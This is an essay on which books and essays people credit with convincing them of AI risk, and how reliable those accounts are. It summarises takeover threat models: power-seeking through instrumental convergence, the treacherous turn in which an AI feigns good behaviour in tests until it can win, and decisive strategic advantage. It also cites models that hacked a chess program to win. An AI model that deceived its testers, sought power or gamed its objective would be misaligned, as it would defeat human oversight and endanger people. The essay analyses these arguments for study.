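# Texts that people credit with convincing them of AI risk, and how far their accounts can be trusted

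## What it means for a text to have convinced someone

Many people who worry that advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity say that a particular book or series of essays convinced them. Joseph Guyer (2026), who writes about finance for an asset management firm, gives a typical account in *The Neglected Read #4*. He reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his title, he calls it "The Book That Made Me Take the Risk of Artificial Superintelligence Seriously" (superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human). But he says he picked it up because, after years of praising AI in print, he had begun to wonder about its downsides and wanted an expert who approached the subject from ethics. He also admits that he has "no idea" what growing an AI looks like in practice, though the book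 devotes several pages to it and bases much of its argument on it.

Whether the book convinced Guyer depends on what "convinced" means. His review is a conversion account, a first-person report of coming to take AI risk seriously. Calling it a conversion does not imply that the belief is true or false.

### The case for AI risk in outline

AI risk here means the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a leading version of the argument, in six premises, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates in order to criticise it. A plainer version is 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, which Fenwick and Qureshi (2025) wrote for that career-advice organisation. Merged, they come to five steps:

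1. People will be able to build AI systems that carry out long plans, understand their own situation and outperform humans at most work, and companies have strong commercial reasons to build them.
2. Developers do not know how to give such systems the goals they intend.
3. Some systems with unintended goals will seek power, because money, computing capacity and staying switched on help with almost any goal.
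4. Those systems could succeed in taking control from humanity, for example as hundreds of millions of copies working together.
5. Humanity would not get control back, and the loss would be a catastrophe comparable to extinction.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) reduces all this to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity.

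Small experiments illustrate the second step. Researchers asked some AI models only to win at chess, and the models hacked the program so that it declared checkmate. Another system was trained on a simple racing game in which a shiny coin always lay along its route. When researchers moved the coin, the system kept veering towards it and sometimes lost. Everyone agrees that such things happen, but Thorstad disputes that they scale. He points out that a system that cared slightly too much about humans drinking green tea would count as misaligned but would threaten no one.

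He mainly disputes the third step. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. Likewise, an AI system that would find power useful wouldn't necessarily disempower humanity to get it. He adds that when he gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to consider infecting people with tumours to speed up the research. 80,000 Hours argues, however, that a capable system with other goals might work out that acting as its developers wish is the best way to keep those goals. This disagreement is one of the main cruxes, because good behaviour reassures only someone who already thinks it reveals the system's goals.

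The probabilities of the steps also multiply, because Carlsmith treats each premise as conditional on the ones before it. Someone who gives each of the five steps 90% ends at about 59%, and someone who gives each 50% ends at about 3%. A text that argues well for only one step can therefore matter a great deal. If it raises that step from 20% to 60%, the total triples. When a reader reports that a book changed their mind, it helps to ask which step changed.

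### Canonical texts and the accounts of their readers

A canonical text is one that many people independently name as having shaped their view of AI risk. People usually name Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Yudkowsky's essays known as the Sequences, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) and Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* series. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) is sceptical of AI catastrophe but still credits Bostrom's book, more than any other, with moving the worry from "silly" to "serious".

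"Independently" is the hard part of that definition. The welcome page of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, recommends the Sequences to newcomers as background reading. If a thousand members later name the Sequences, some of that agreement comes from the recommendation, so their reports provide less information than they would if each member had found the Sequences independently.

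Readers give their accounts in blog posts, book reviews, interviews, forum comments and survey answers, and the form affects what they say. A reviewer writes within days or weeks of finishing and has to say something about the book. An interviewer who asks "what changed your mind?" assumes that something did. A survey may have people tick texts on a list, which gets comparable answers from many people but almost no detail.

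### Three meanings of "this book convinced me"

A reader who says a text convinced them may mean that its argument did. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies review part 2*, by the pseudonymous blogger cipher, is close to a pure case. Cipher's first review, published after reading to page 49 of 233, called the book's arguments simplistic. After finishing the book, cipher agreed with its central thesis on the grounds that nobody knows how to align a superintelligent AI, meaning how to make it behave as its creators intend. This is step two of the outline. Cipher still rejected other parts of the book, including its talk of what present systems "want".

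Even so, cipher was not persuaded by the argument alone. Yudkowsky and Soares include a fifty-page story about an AI that escapes and undermines civilisation, and although cipher found the plot full of holes, cipher also found that it made the general thrust easier to accept. It also helped that cipher repaired the argument, filling in a missing premise by deciding, after some reflection, that Yudkowsky and Soares must mean the industry's push to build autonomous agents.

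Or the reader may mean that the book put words to a view they already held. Guyer was uneasy about AI before he read the book, which made his unease clearer and gave him words for it. This helps a reader state the worry, defend it and act on it, but it is a smaller change of belief than his title suggests. A prior leaning is a belief, value or interest, held before reading, that makes the text's conclusion easier to accept. *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) describes a long-standing one. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, had worried quietly about AI since he was a teenager in the 1980s, alongside nuclear war, acid rain and the ozone hole. He set the worry aside for decades, hoping that unexpected progress would dispose of it. By his account, only the urgency has changed recently. If he had read *Superintelligence* in 2014 and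 praised it, nobody could have told from the praise alone that his worry was thirty years old.

The remaining possibility is that the author's standing, or other people's reception of the book, moved the reader. Doof Media's *Superintelligence Manufacturing Credibility* (2015) makes this claim about Bostrom. The reviewer had believed in AI risk for about ten years and found nothing in *Superintelligence* that others, often Yudkowsky, had not already said. In the reviewer's account, critics had been able to dismiss Yudkowsky as a high school dropout who wrote Harry Potter fan fiction, but they could not do that with Bostrom, an Oxford professor, and serious people began to discuss the same ideas openly. The reviewer is guessing at what other people thought, and overstates the case by calling credibility the book's whole purpose. The comparison is still useful because the two authors presented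 roughly the same ideas but differed in standing.

Being swayed by someone's standing is not necessarily a mistake, because an expert's endorsement is some evidence that a claim survives scrutiny. The quality of the opposition is also evidence. In a comment under Noosphere89's *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (2025), the LessWrong user Raemon recalls holding back for a while because clever people might be able to argue anyone into believing in AI risk whether or not it was real. Over four years, Raemon grew more confident in the texts' arguments, partly because the critics seemed not to address the main points.

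Philosophers study a version of this problem as the basing relation, the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* explains that, on causal theories, a belief rests on a reason only if the reason caused the belief in an appropriate way. On rival theories listed in *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017), the link depends on whether the reason seems good to the believer, whether the believer would revise or drop the belief on losing the reason, or what the believer would say to defend the belief. A conversion account is decent evidence of what its writer finds convincing and would say in defence, but much weaker evidence of what caused the belief. People usually want to know the cause when they ask whether a book convinced someone.

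### The counterfactual effect

A book's counterfactual effect on a reader is the difference between what the reader believes now and what they would have believed at the same date without reading it. Suppose a reader put the probability of AI catastrophe at 5% before reading a book and puts it at 40% now. If new AI systems released in the meantime would have raised the reader's estimate to 30% without the book, the book's counterfactual effect is 10 percentage points, even though the estimate rose by 35.

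Survey researchers have had to make the same distinction. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) found that when a survey asks people how a piece of information changed their attitude, many report their current attitude rather than the change. They propose asking what the person would think without the information, which in the example is the missing 30%.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, describes a real case, his own, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He read Russell's *Human Compatible* before publication and understood the argument intellectually. It made him more aware of a possible existential risk, but he still believed that AI research was on a good path, and human-level AI still looked to him decades to centuries away. Within a month or two of ChatGPT's release, its fluency had impressed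 him, and GPT-4 then showed visible progress in reasoning. By the middle of 2023 he put human-level AI at 5 to 20 years away, with 90% confidence, and had signed a letter asking for caution about more powerful systems. In terms of the outline, Russell's book had given him step two, and the new systems made step one seem close.

The book may still have contributed. Perhaps ChatGPT alarmed Bengio as much as it did because he already knew Russell's argument. When causes work together like this, there is no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose, in the invented example, that the book alone would have taken the reader from 5% to 8%, the new systems alone to 30%, and the two together to 40%. The book would then add 3 percentage points without the new systems and 10 with them.

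The effect can also exceed the visible change. If a reader's estimate of the risk stays at 20% for ten years but would have drifted down to 10% without the book, the book's effect is 10 points. It also depends on whether the reader would have found the same ideas elsewhere. Someone who had never opened *Superintelligence* might have met them in Yudkowsky's essays a year later. In that case the book's effect is small, but the argument's effect may still be large.

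### Why argument and prior leaning can both be at work

People often debate conversion accounts as if the reader had either followed an argument or confirmed a hunch. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows that the two can go together. Write the belief as odds, the chance that the risk is real against the chance that it is not. Then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

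where the likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is if the risk is real than if it isn't.

If a book's evidence for catastrophe has a likelihood ratio of five, it multiplies a reader's odds by five. A reader who starts at 1% has odds of 1 to 99, which become 5 to 99, or about 5%. A reader who starts at 20% has odds of 1 to 4, which become 5 to 4, or about 56%. The first reader has gained 4 points and probably forgets the book, while the second has gained 36, now thinks catastrophe more likely than not, and may well write a blog post about it.

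Both readers gave the evidence exactly the same weight. So even if most people who credit a text were already inclined to agree with it, the argument may still have influenced them. An argument that influenced readers with different starting points would produce the same pattern. The starting point is not necessarily a bias, either. The 20% might come from years of watching the technology improve or from a taste for science fiction, and the formula works the same way in both cases.

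Confirmation of earlier leanings is worrying when the leaning changes the weight a reader gives the evidence as well as the reader's starting point. The inclined reader treats a chapter as multiplying the odds by five, while the doubtful reader treats the same chapter as multiplying them by 1.5 and ends at about 1.5%. Changes in percentage points cannot distinguish this from a difference in starting point alone, because the inclined reader moves further in both cases. Changes in odds can, at least in principle, but they don't show which reader weighed the chapter correctly, and the doubtful reader may have spotted a flaw.

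Able and sincere writers can also make a persuasive case for a danger that does not exist. How far a book should shift a reader's belief therefore depends on how much more often a case this strong appears when the danger is real than when it is not. That ratio may be well below what readers feel it to be, and nobody knows it for any of the canonical texts.

### What each explanation predicts

If a text convinces people by its argument, then those whom a researcher assigns to read it should end up more worried than similar people who did not read it. Their odds should change by about the same factor whether they first put the risk at 1% or 20%. They should be able to name the step in the argument that persuaded them, and should become less worried when someone shows them a fault in it. The text should be about as persuasive under an unknown author's name. A reader's earlier writing, like cipher's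 first review, should show a different opinion.

If a prior leaning is the main cause, people should have had the worry, or a similar one, before they read the text, and should have chosen the text because of it. Assigned readers without the leaning should hardly change their minds. Readers with the leaning should keep the belief even if the argument is refuted, and soon find a new argument for it. The text's counterfactual effect should be small, because inclined people who never read it should reach much the same view another way.

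If an author's standing and a book's reception are what persuade people, belief should rise after famous people endorse the book, even among those who never open it, and the same text should persuade fewer people under an obscure name. Readers' friends should also predict their views better than the books they have read. Nielsen expects something similar. He sees few people change their minds about AI risk, and thinks that when someone starts with a strong intuition, only a change among their friends is likely to shift it. He attributes this more to weak arguments on both sides than to the people themselves. One counterexample is cipher, though cipher's objections came from only a few weeks of reading and were not a settled position.

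People who read a text, finish it and write about it differ from those who do not, and this selection could produce many glowing accounts under any of these explanations. Noosphere89 quotes the economist Philip Trammell on how this works. People hear a first round of arguments, and those who find it too weak leave; the rest hear a second round, and so on. How strong an argument seems to a given person depends partly on chance. If each of five rounds loses 30% of the people who reach it, about 17% get to the end, and nearly everyone who knows the whole case believes it. Each person who left did so over an objection that most of the others would reject, so the believers feel very secure. This happens whether the claim is true or false. Trammell predicts that if people chosen at random had to hear every round, most would not be persuaded.

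## Superintelligence and the LessWrong Sequences

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes one long argument, so it is fair to ask readers it convinced which step convinced them. The Sequences are several hundred essays, mostly about how to reason, so someone who credits them with a change of mind about AI may not have been convinced by any single step.

### Bostrom's argument

*The Philosopher of Doomsday* (The New Yorker, 2015) called *Superintelligence* a "dense meditation" and a curious book to see on the best-seller list.

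Bostrom's *Superintelligence* starts from an idea nearly fifty years older. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat every human at all intellectual activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Carson (2016) gave the book five stars in reading notes and copied out this passage from it, including Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which is what most of the book is about.

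Bostrom calls the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff. He writes its speed as

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes. At first people supply nearly all the effort. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so the effort grows as the system gets smarter. How fast the system improves from then on depends on recalcitrance.

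An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the system's intelligence is 1 at the crossover, effort grows in proportion to intelligence, and the system initially improves at a rate of 50% a year.

| As intelligence grows, recalcitrance | Intelligence after 1 year | Intelligence after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| falls in proportion | 2.0 | no value: the formula reaches infinity after 2 years |
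| stays the same | 1.6 | 148 |
| rises in proportion | 1.5 | 6 |
| rises with the square of intelligence | 1.4 | 3.3 |

No real system becomes infinitely intelligent, because hardware and physics set limits. But the four cases, which look similar after a year, differ greatly after ten, so early progress can't show which one is correct. Bostrom gives reasons to expect low recalcitrance around human level. Developers may own far more computing power than their software uses well, in which case one good idea would let the software use it, and a system that can read could absorb a large part of the internet quickly. He concludes that a takeoff, if it comes, will probably be explosive. Someone who thinks that each discovery in AI is harder than the last will pick a lower row of the table and find the rest of the book less urgent.

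Bostrom thinks the speed of takeoff matters because it affects whether one project can gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources big enough to take over the world completely. Suppose the leading AI project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If takeoff lasts a week, the leader has a superintelligence before the rival's takeoff has begun. If it lasts ten years, a six-month lead hardly matters, and several systems of similar strength develop side by side. Bostrom expects the winner of a fast takeoff to use its advantage to become a singleton, a single decision-maker at the top of the world order. The United States did not conquer the world when it alone had nuclear weapons, but he thinks an AI would have less of the caution and internal disagreement that hold governments back.

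A singleton would not necessarily be bad, but Bostrom argues that high intelligence would not guarantee that it was wise or kind. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals, and an agent can have this skill without having good goals. His best-known example, which Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* retells, is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It might decide that the atoms in human bodies would be more useful as raw material.

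The AI is dangerous, even though it doesn't hate anyone, because a few intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence and lists five such goals: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, developing better technology and acquiring resources. All five would help an AI make paper clips or cure cancer. This is the third step in the outline of the case for AI risk, the one that Thorstad disputes with his example of the bank he wouldn't rob.

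Bostrom doubts that developers can rely on testing to catch a dangerous AI, because of what he calls the treacherous turn. While an AI with unwanted goals is weak, it has a motive to behave well, because its developers would otherwise correct it or switch it off. Once it is strong enough to win, it loses that motive and strikes without warning. Both a safe system and a dangerous one clever enough to wait would therefore behave well in tests.

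By Bayes' rule, a passed test is evidence of safety only to the extent that a dangerous system would have failed it. If a dangerous system would pass every time, as a safe one would, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass is no evidence of safety. If a dangerous system would fail 20% of tests and a safe system would fail none, each pass multiplies the odds of safety by 1.25, and ten passes multiply them by about 9 if the failures are independent. So it matters a great deal whether AI systems go through a period in which they want to deceive people but are still bad at it. A reader who expects such a period can accept that the treacherous turn is possible and still hope to see it coming.

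### What the reader has to add

Bostrom argues for these steps at length, but they don't add up to a high probability of catastrophe unless the reader adds several premises, some of which he supports and some of which he mostly assumes:

- Human-level AI will arrive, and soon enough to worry about. Bostrom reports surveys of experts on this and commits himself to little.
- Recalcitrance will not rise steeply. The decisive strategic advantage depends on this, though a reader can also reach catastrophe by a slower route in which many AI systems gradually take over.
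- The system will be an agent with a final goal that it pursues everywhere and without limit. The paper-clip AI is dangerous because it never has enough paper clips. An AI that wanted a hundred of them, or that had no lasting goals, would have much less reason to take over the world.
- Its goal will probably be a bad one. The orthogonality thesis establishes at most that a superintelligence could have almost any goal. Bostrom bridges the gap by arguing that a crude goal is much easier to build into a machine than something like human flourishing. In 2014 he was thinking largely of goals that programmers would have to specify.
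- Superior intelligence will be enough to overpower people who have armies, laws and the ability to pull plugs, and who may have other AI systems on their side.

Readers fill these gaps differently, which is one reason two people can finish the same book, agree that the reasoning is good, and still put the risk at 2% and 60%. Critics have since attacked most of the premises.

The steps also don't settle what anyone should do. In a review also titled *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) interprets Bostrom as wanting heavy regulation of advanced AI, perhaps with research restricted to a small, government-approved group. Goertzel is the chairman of an AI company, Novamente. Elon Musk concluded from Bostrom's book only that people should be careful.

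### What readers said Superintelligence did for them

Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, gave the book its most famous endorsement. Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reproduces two of his Twitter posts from August 2014. In one he called the book "worth reading", said that people need to be "super careful with AI", and added: "Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In the other he hoped that humans are not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main one.)

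Musk recommended *Superintelligence* in his posts but did not say that it had changed his mind. He named no step of its argument, and his comparison with nuclear weapons conveys the size of the danger but not how it would come about. He had also been interested in powerful AI for some time. International Business Times' *Elon Musk* reported that he had already invested in Vicarious, a company that aimed at human-level intelligence in vision, language and movement. A post of 140 characters leaves little room to explain what persuaded him, so his silence is only weak evidence that the book did not move him. Still, anyone who counts him as a convert of the book needs another source.

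Musk's recommendation probably influenced other people's beliefs more than the book had influenced his. This fits the Doof Media reviewer's point about credibility, since the ideas now had the backing of an Oxford professor and a famous engineer. Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, reviewed the book in the journal *Futures* under the title *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015). Some coverage missed the book's argument. International Business Times said the book "involves a robot uprising", which poorly describes a treatise on recalcitrance and final goals. Bostrom (2015) complained about this kind of response in *A Difficult Topic*. He thought that people form opinions about superintelligence too quickly, "assimilate any complex new idea to a familiar cliché", and for some reason always want to talk about science fiction.

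Sam Altman wrote more than Musk did. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in a bracketed aside he described Bostrom's book as "the best thing I've seen on this topic". He ran the start-up investor Y Combinator at the time and helped to found OpenAI at the end of that year.

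His post contains much of the book's argument in his own words. He says a machine need not be evil to kill everyone, because it may not care about people either way, which is close to the orthogonality thesis. He compares it to people washing their hands, who bear the bacteria no ill will. He also describes instrumental convergence: most goals could make use of resources that humans are using now, and survival is a useful subgoal for many others. He thinks progress could look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", though it might also be so gradual that people barely notice. He doesn't mention the treacherous turn or the decisive strategic advantage.

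Altman gives a source for these ideas in only two places, and neither source is Bostrom. As a student in Stanford's AI laboratory he learned that "programs often achieve their fitness function in unpredicted ways", a fitness function being whatever a program is set to maximise. His undergraduate adviser had told him that brain research made it seem possible that a single algorithm lay behind intelligence. So he had learned about the second step of the outline, that developers don't know how to give systems the goals they intend, years before he could have read about it in *Superintelligence*. Altman had also planned to write only about what to do, and added the part about why to be afraid after readers of his drafts told him he needed it, which suggests he had taken the danger for granted for a while. The book may have sharpened his reasons or given him confidence to publish them, but we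 can't tell which from the post.

The investor Ian Hogarth, who later led the British government's AI taskforce, took notes as he read *Superintelligence* and posted them after finishing the book on a flight. *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom* begins its list of what stood out to him with surveys in which AI experts put the chance of human-level machines by 2040 at 50%. Hogarth remarks that such experts are plausibly on the optimistic side. The surveys concern the first step of the outline, whether people will be able to build such systems, and are the part of the book that relies least on philosophy. Notes like his and Carson's have an advantage over later stories because readers write them before knowing what the book will come to mean to them, though they may record only what caught the reader's attention.

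*No-one in my org puts money in their pension*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the fullest account of reading *Superintelligence*. Its writer belonged to the London branch of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. On a retreat in the summer of 2017, a researcher from Google DeepMind told the writer that AI able to do anything a human can do was coming soon and would be the most important thing humanity had ever done. "I don't really believe him," the essay records. After many other surprising conversations, the writer decided in the summer of 2018 to read more, and listened to Bostrom's book while cycling round Richmond Park.

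The essay mentions orthogonality, the usefulness of power for a wide range of goals, and the long list of safety measures that Bostrom considers and mostly finds inadequate. At first the writer thought "It sounds like science fiction" and "I don't feel that concerned," and was more worried about sunburn. After the arguments had been "swimming around" for several weeks, the danger began to feel like an approaching storm. Then a friend at a dinner said that experts expected powerful AI to take at least another 40 years, and the danger felt a little more distant.

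The writer had accepted that a superintelligence would be dangerous, but not yet that it would come soon, so one remark from a friend about timing was enough to lower the worry. The worry had returned by early 2023, and the writer lists possible causes: earlier beliefs about how hard alignment is, OpenAI's rapid advances, repeated posts about doom, winter darkness, a tendency to anxiety and a lack of secure funding. A month later the writer thought it through with a friend and arrived at an estimate of "maybe like 20%".

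This is a better account than most, because the writer doesn't tell a tidy story and warns that their memory is "so so". Even so, it is hard to tell how much difference the book made. Someone who spent those years among effective altruists in London would have come across orthogonality without the audiobook. Conversations led the writer to the book, another conversation undid part of its effect, and much of the remaining change in their views came from new AI systems. The book seems to have given them the reason for thinking that a very capable AI would be dangerous at all, which the man from DeepMind had not.

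### The argument in the Sequences

Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences between 2006 and 2009, sometimes posting an essay a day, first on the blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong. His institute published an edited collection in 2015 as *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. Most of the essays are about ordinary thinking. Yudkowsky argues that a belief should lead its holder to expect some experiences and not others. He also argues that people should adjust their beliefs by degrees in response to evidence, as Bayes' rule prescribes, and that they usually adjust them too little.

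One of the essays, "The Bottom Line", is directly relevant to conversion accounts. Yudkowsky imagines two sealed boxes, one of which holds a diamond, and a clever man whom the owner of box B has hired to argue that it holds the diamond. The man first writes "and therefore, box B contains the diamond", then fills the space above with the best arguments he can find. The arguments may be true, but they had no part in the conclusion, which depended only on who was paying him. Yudkowsky wants readers to ask what actually determined their own conclusions. If someone's existing leaning decided the matter before they started reading, the reasons they give afterwards likewise had no part in it. Readers of the Sequences know about this danger, and knowing about it may make their accounts more honest or may only help them sound as if they had checked.

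A smaller group of essays is about AI. One argues that human minds occupy a tiny region of the space of possible minds, because they share a brain design and an evolutionary history, and that people who imagine an AI tend to imagine something from the same region. Yudkowsky considers only the minds that could be described in a trillion bits. There are 2 to the power of a trillion such descriptions, a number with about 300 billion digits, so any claim that "all minds would do this" has that many chances to be false. This defeats the idea that every intelligent being must value kindness, and so supports much the same conclusion as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. It doesn't show which minds engineers are likely to build, because they don't pick minds at random and today's models learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

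The next part of the argument is that human values are complex. Yudkowsky imagines a device that can bring about any outcome its owner describes. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the owner asks for her to be far from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The owner could add that she must be alive, then unhurt, then that nobody else may be harmed, but the wish would still be incomplete because it relied on everything the owner cares about. Yudkowsky attributes this complexity to evolution. Natural selection favoured only the spread of genes, but it produced creatures with many separate desires, such as those for company, food, novelty, fairness and play, and no short formula covers them all.

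He then argues that value is also fragile. Suppose an AI pursued everything humans care about except that it had no notion of boredom. It might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever. The future would contain almost everything people value and still be close to worthless. If that is right, getting an AI's goals nearly right isn't good enough.

Thorstad's example of the AI that cares too much about green tea supports the opposite conclusion. Much of the disagreement is about how aggressively the AI pursues its goals. A mild preference for green tea does no harm in a system that has many other concerns and acts within limits, but the same small error could do great harm in a system that rearranges the whole world to suit its goals. Readers of the Sequences, like readers of Bostrom, have to add the premise that AI will be of the second type. They also have to believe that an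 AI won't pick up complex human values from its training. Models can now describe those values quite well, but understanding what people want is different from having the same goals.

### Why readers credit a way of thinking

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, says of these essays, "Half of what I know, I know from the Less Wrong Sequences." He credits the rest to his medical training. This is a large claim, but it includes no argument about AI. People who give this kind of credit are saying that the essays changed how they judge arguments in general.

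A change in how someone reasons can affect what they believe about AI, even if the essays that caused it don't discuss AI. Suppose a reader puts the risk at 2% and then reads Bostrom's argument. If they usually dismiss strange conclusions, the argument might multiply their odds by 1.5, raising their estimate to about 3%. If the Sequences have taught them to take a strange conclusion seriously when they can't find the mistake, it might multiply their odds by 4, raising their estimate to about 7.5%. The essays on reasoning would have had no effect by themselves, and Bostrom's book would have had much less effect without them. The reader could truthfully credit either one. An account that names the Sequences may therefore describe a real influence even when its writer can't point to a single claim about AI.

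The new habit may have made the reader better at weighing evidence, or just easier to persuade with long, clever arguments for odd conclusions. One sign of which happened would be how often the same reader rejects such arguments on other subjects.

The style also appeals to some people more than others. In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, someone replying to Metz, a New York Times reporter, compares Yudkowsky with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose books had made much the same promises of immortality and superintelligence. The person replying suggests that Kurzweil's visions sounded like religion, while Yudkowsky's philosophy was credible to people in Silicon Valley who already spoke the language of science and technology. This is one observer's guess. If it is right, a taste for this kind of reasoning predisposes readers to be convinced, which would help explain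 why so many of these accounts come from programmers and mathematicians.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to make AI safe, found the forum early, but his account doesn't credit any text with convincing him. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, where he and Greenblatt look back on their views, he mentions being "a child reading lesswrong.com in the dark days of 2010". He remembers feeling that the future would be pretty good if AI didn't kill everyone, so he evidently had the risk in mind by then.

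Shlegeris does describe reacting to the other side. In an interview with Greenberg (2022), *Taking pleasure in being wrong*, he said that most people in about 2010 thought the idea of such a danger was crazy, and that their hasty arguments against it were easy to see through. He still thinks he was right to distrust those arguments. But he also assumed that his own picture must be accurate, and he now says he was "quite wrong about most of my specific beliefs" about how AI would develop and how it might threaten humanity. The LessWrong user Raemon grew more confident for a similar reason.

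In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, a question-and-answer session from 2019, Shlegeris also says that before this he "felt extremely alienated from society" and therefore looked more critically at common beliefs. He thinks this made him weird in many ways, mostly bad, but also led him to conclusions he still holds, such as that people are callous about animal suffering. He leaned towards unpopular conclusions in general, and AI risk was one of them. He kept his belief in AI risk after giving up most of the details that had once supported it, as one would expect if the leaning had produced the belief. A more charitable explanation is that the broad case needs only a few of the steps, and the details he got wrong were never among them. He doesn't name the steps, so readers can't tell from his account which explanation is right.

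### Which text convinced Jaan Tallinn

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and one of the largest donors to work on AI risk, does say which step in the argument persuaded him. Asked in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* (2018) which early arguments had persuaded him most, he answered, "The main realization is the idea of recursive self-improvement." This is Good's idea that an AI able to improve AI could set off a chain of improvements. Tallinn knew the idea came from Good, but had read it on Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky presented it "in a very clear manner that I bought into".

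Popular Science starts the story with a different text. In its account, Tallinn had sold his Skype shares and was looking for something to do when he came across an online essay called "Staring into the Singularity" in 2007 and was hooked. When he found that its author, Yudkowsky, had written more than a thousand other pieces, he wrote a program to collect and order them, then spent most of a year reading them on his phone. The essay isn't part of the Sequences. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its first version to November 1996, when Yudkowsky was 17, a decade before he began the Sequences.

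The two accounts are consistent if the early essay caught Tallinn's interest and the later posts convinced him. Still, listing him under "the Sequences" is slightly misleading. Yudkowsky made much of his argument about recursive self-improvement in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson at the end of 2008, which Yudkowsky's institute later published as a separate book. Someone who reads the Sequences today to find out what convinced Tallinn will read a lot about cognitive biases before reaching that argument.

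After finishing the essays, Tallinn emailed Yudkowsky to say he agreed that preparing for AI to surpass human intelligence was "one of the top tasks for humanity". In a 2011 conversation with Karnofsky about the Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organisation was then called, Tallinn said it was the first group to bring the problem to his attention (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). His is one of the clearer cases of persuasion by argument, because he names a particular step in the argument, his email dates from the time, and none of these sources mentions an earlier worry about AI.

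Tallinn's background probably made him receptive to an argument about software that rewrites itself. He had a background in physics, and he describes judging arguments as a programmer would, by looking for a bug and giving the argument some probability if he can't find one. His view has also changed since. By 2018 he still thought that runaway self-improvement was "one possible way" for things to go badly wrong, but he had added others, including one in which AI systems don't understand themselves well enough to improve quickly and humans nevertheless stop being the best planners on the planet. He says that he became more uncertain as more people entered the field and made plausible arguments, and that he misses the days when there was "just one fairly crisp idea" of what might go wrong. People defending a fixed belief don't usually complain that it has become less clear, so this is some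 evidence against the sceptical reading that he kept the conclusion and found new reasons for it.

Tallinn's own conversion then helped to convince the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price. According to Tallinn, Price wrote that he had heard the arguments many times before, and began to take them seriously because someone with a reputation for practical work in software did. This is a clear example of someone being persuaded by another person's standing, since the arguments had not changed. Tallinn knows that his name has this effect, and speaks of attaching his "brand" to arguments that he thinks are true but that people would otherwise ignore.

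### Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality

Some people came to the Sequences through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction novel that Yudkowsky published online between 2010 and 2015. Harry, raised by a scientist, arrives at Hogwarts determined to run experiments on magic. The book's lessons on reasoning are part of the plot. In chapter 6, which the podcast HPMoR and the Limits of Rationality discusses in *How I Learned to Start Worrying*, Harry tells Professor McGonagall about the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long things will take and how much will go wrong. The book isn't about AI, so it can't have convinced anyone of AI risk by arguing for it directly.

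Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who works on alignment, thinks that *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* may be the best way to make someone want to read the Sequences, which can look opaque at first. It appeals to readers by making them wonder, "what if my thought processes were as clear as Rational!Harry's?" He thinks it is hard to convince busy people that the novel is more than a fun read, especially those who don't read much. He was one of them, and says that luckily he has "a slightly addictive personality and got sucked in". He gave his younger brother a specially printed set before college. Turner's account illustrates a selection effect, since the novel works on people who get through a very long piece of fan fiction, and those who give up after three chapters never write about what it did for them.

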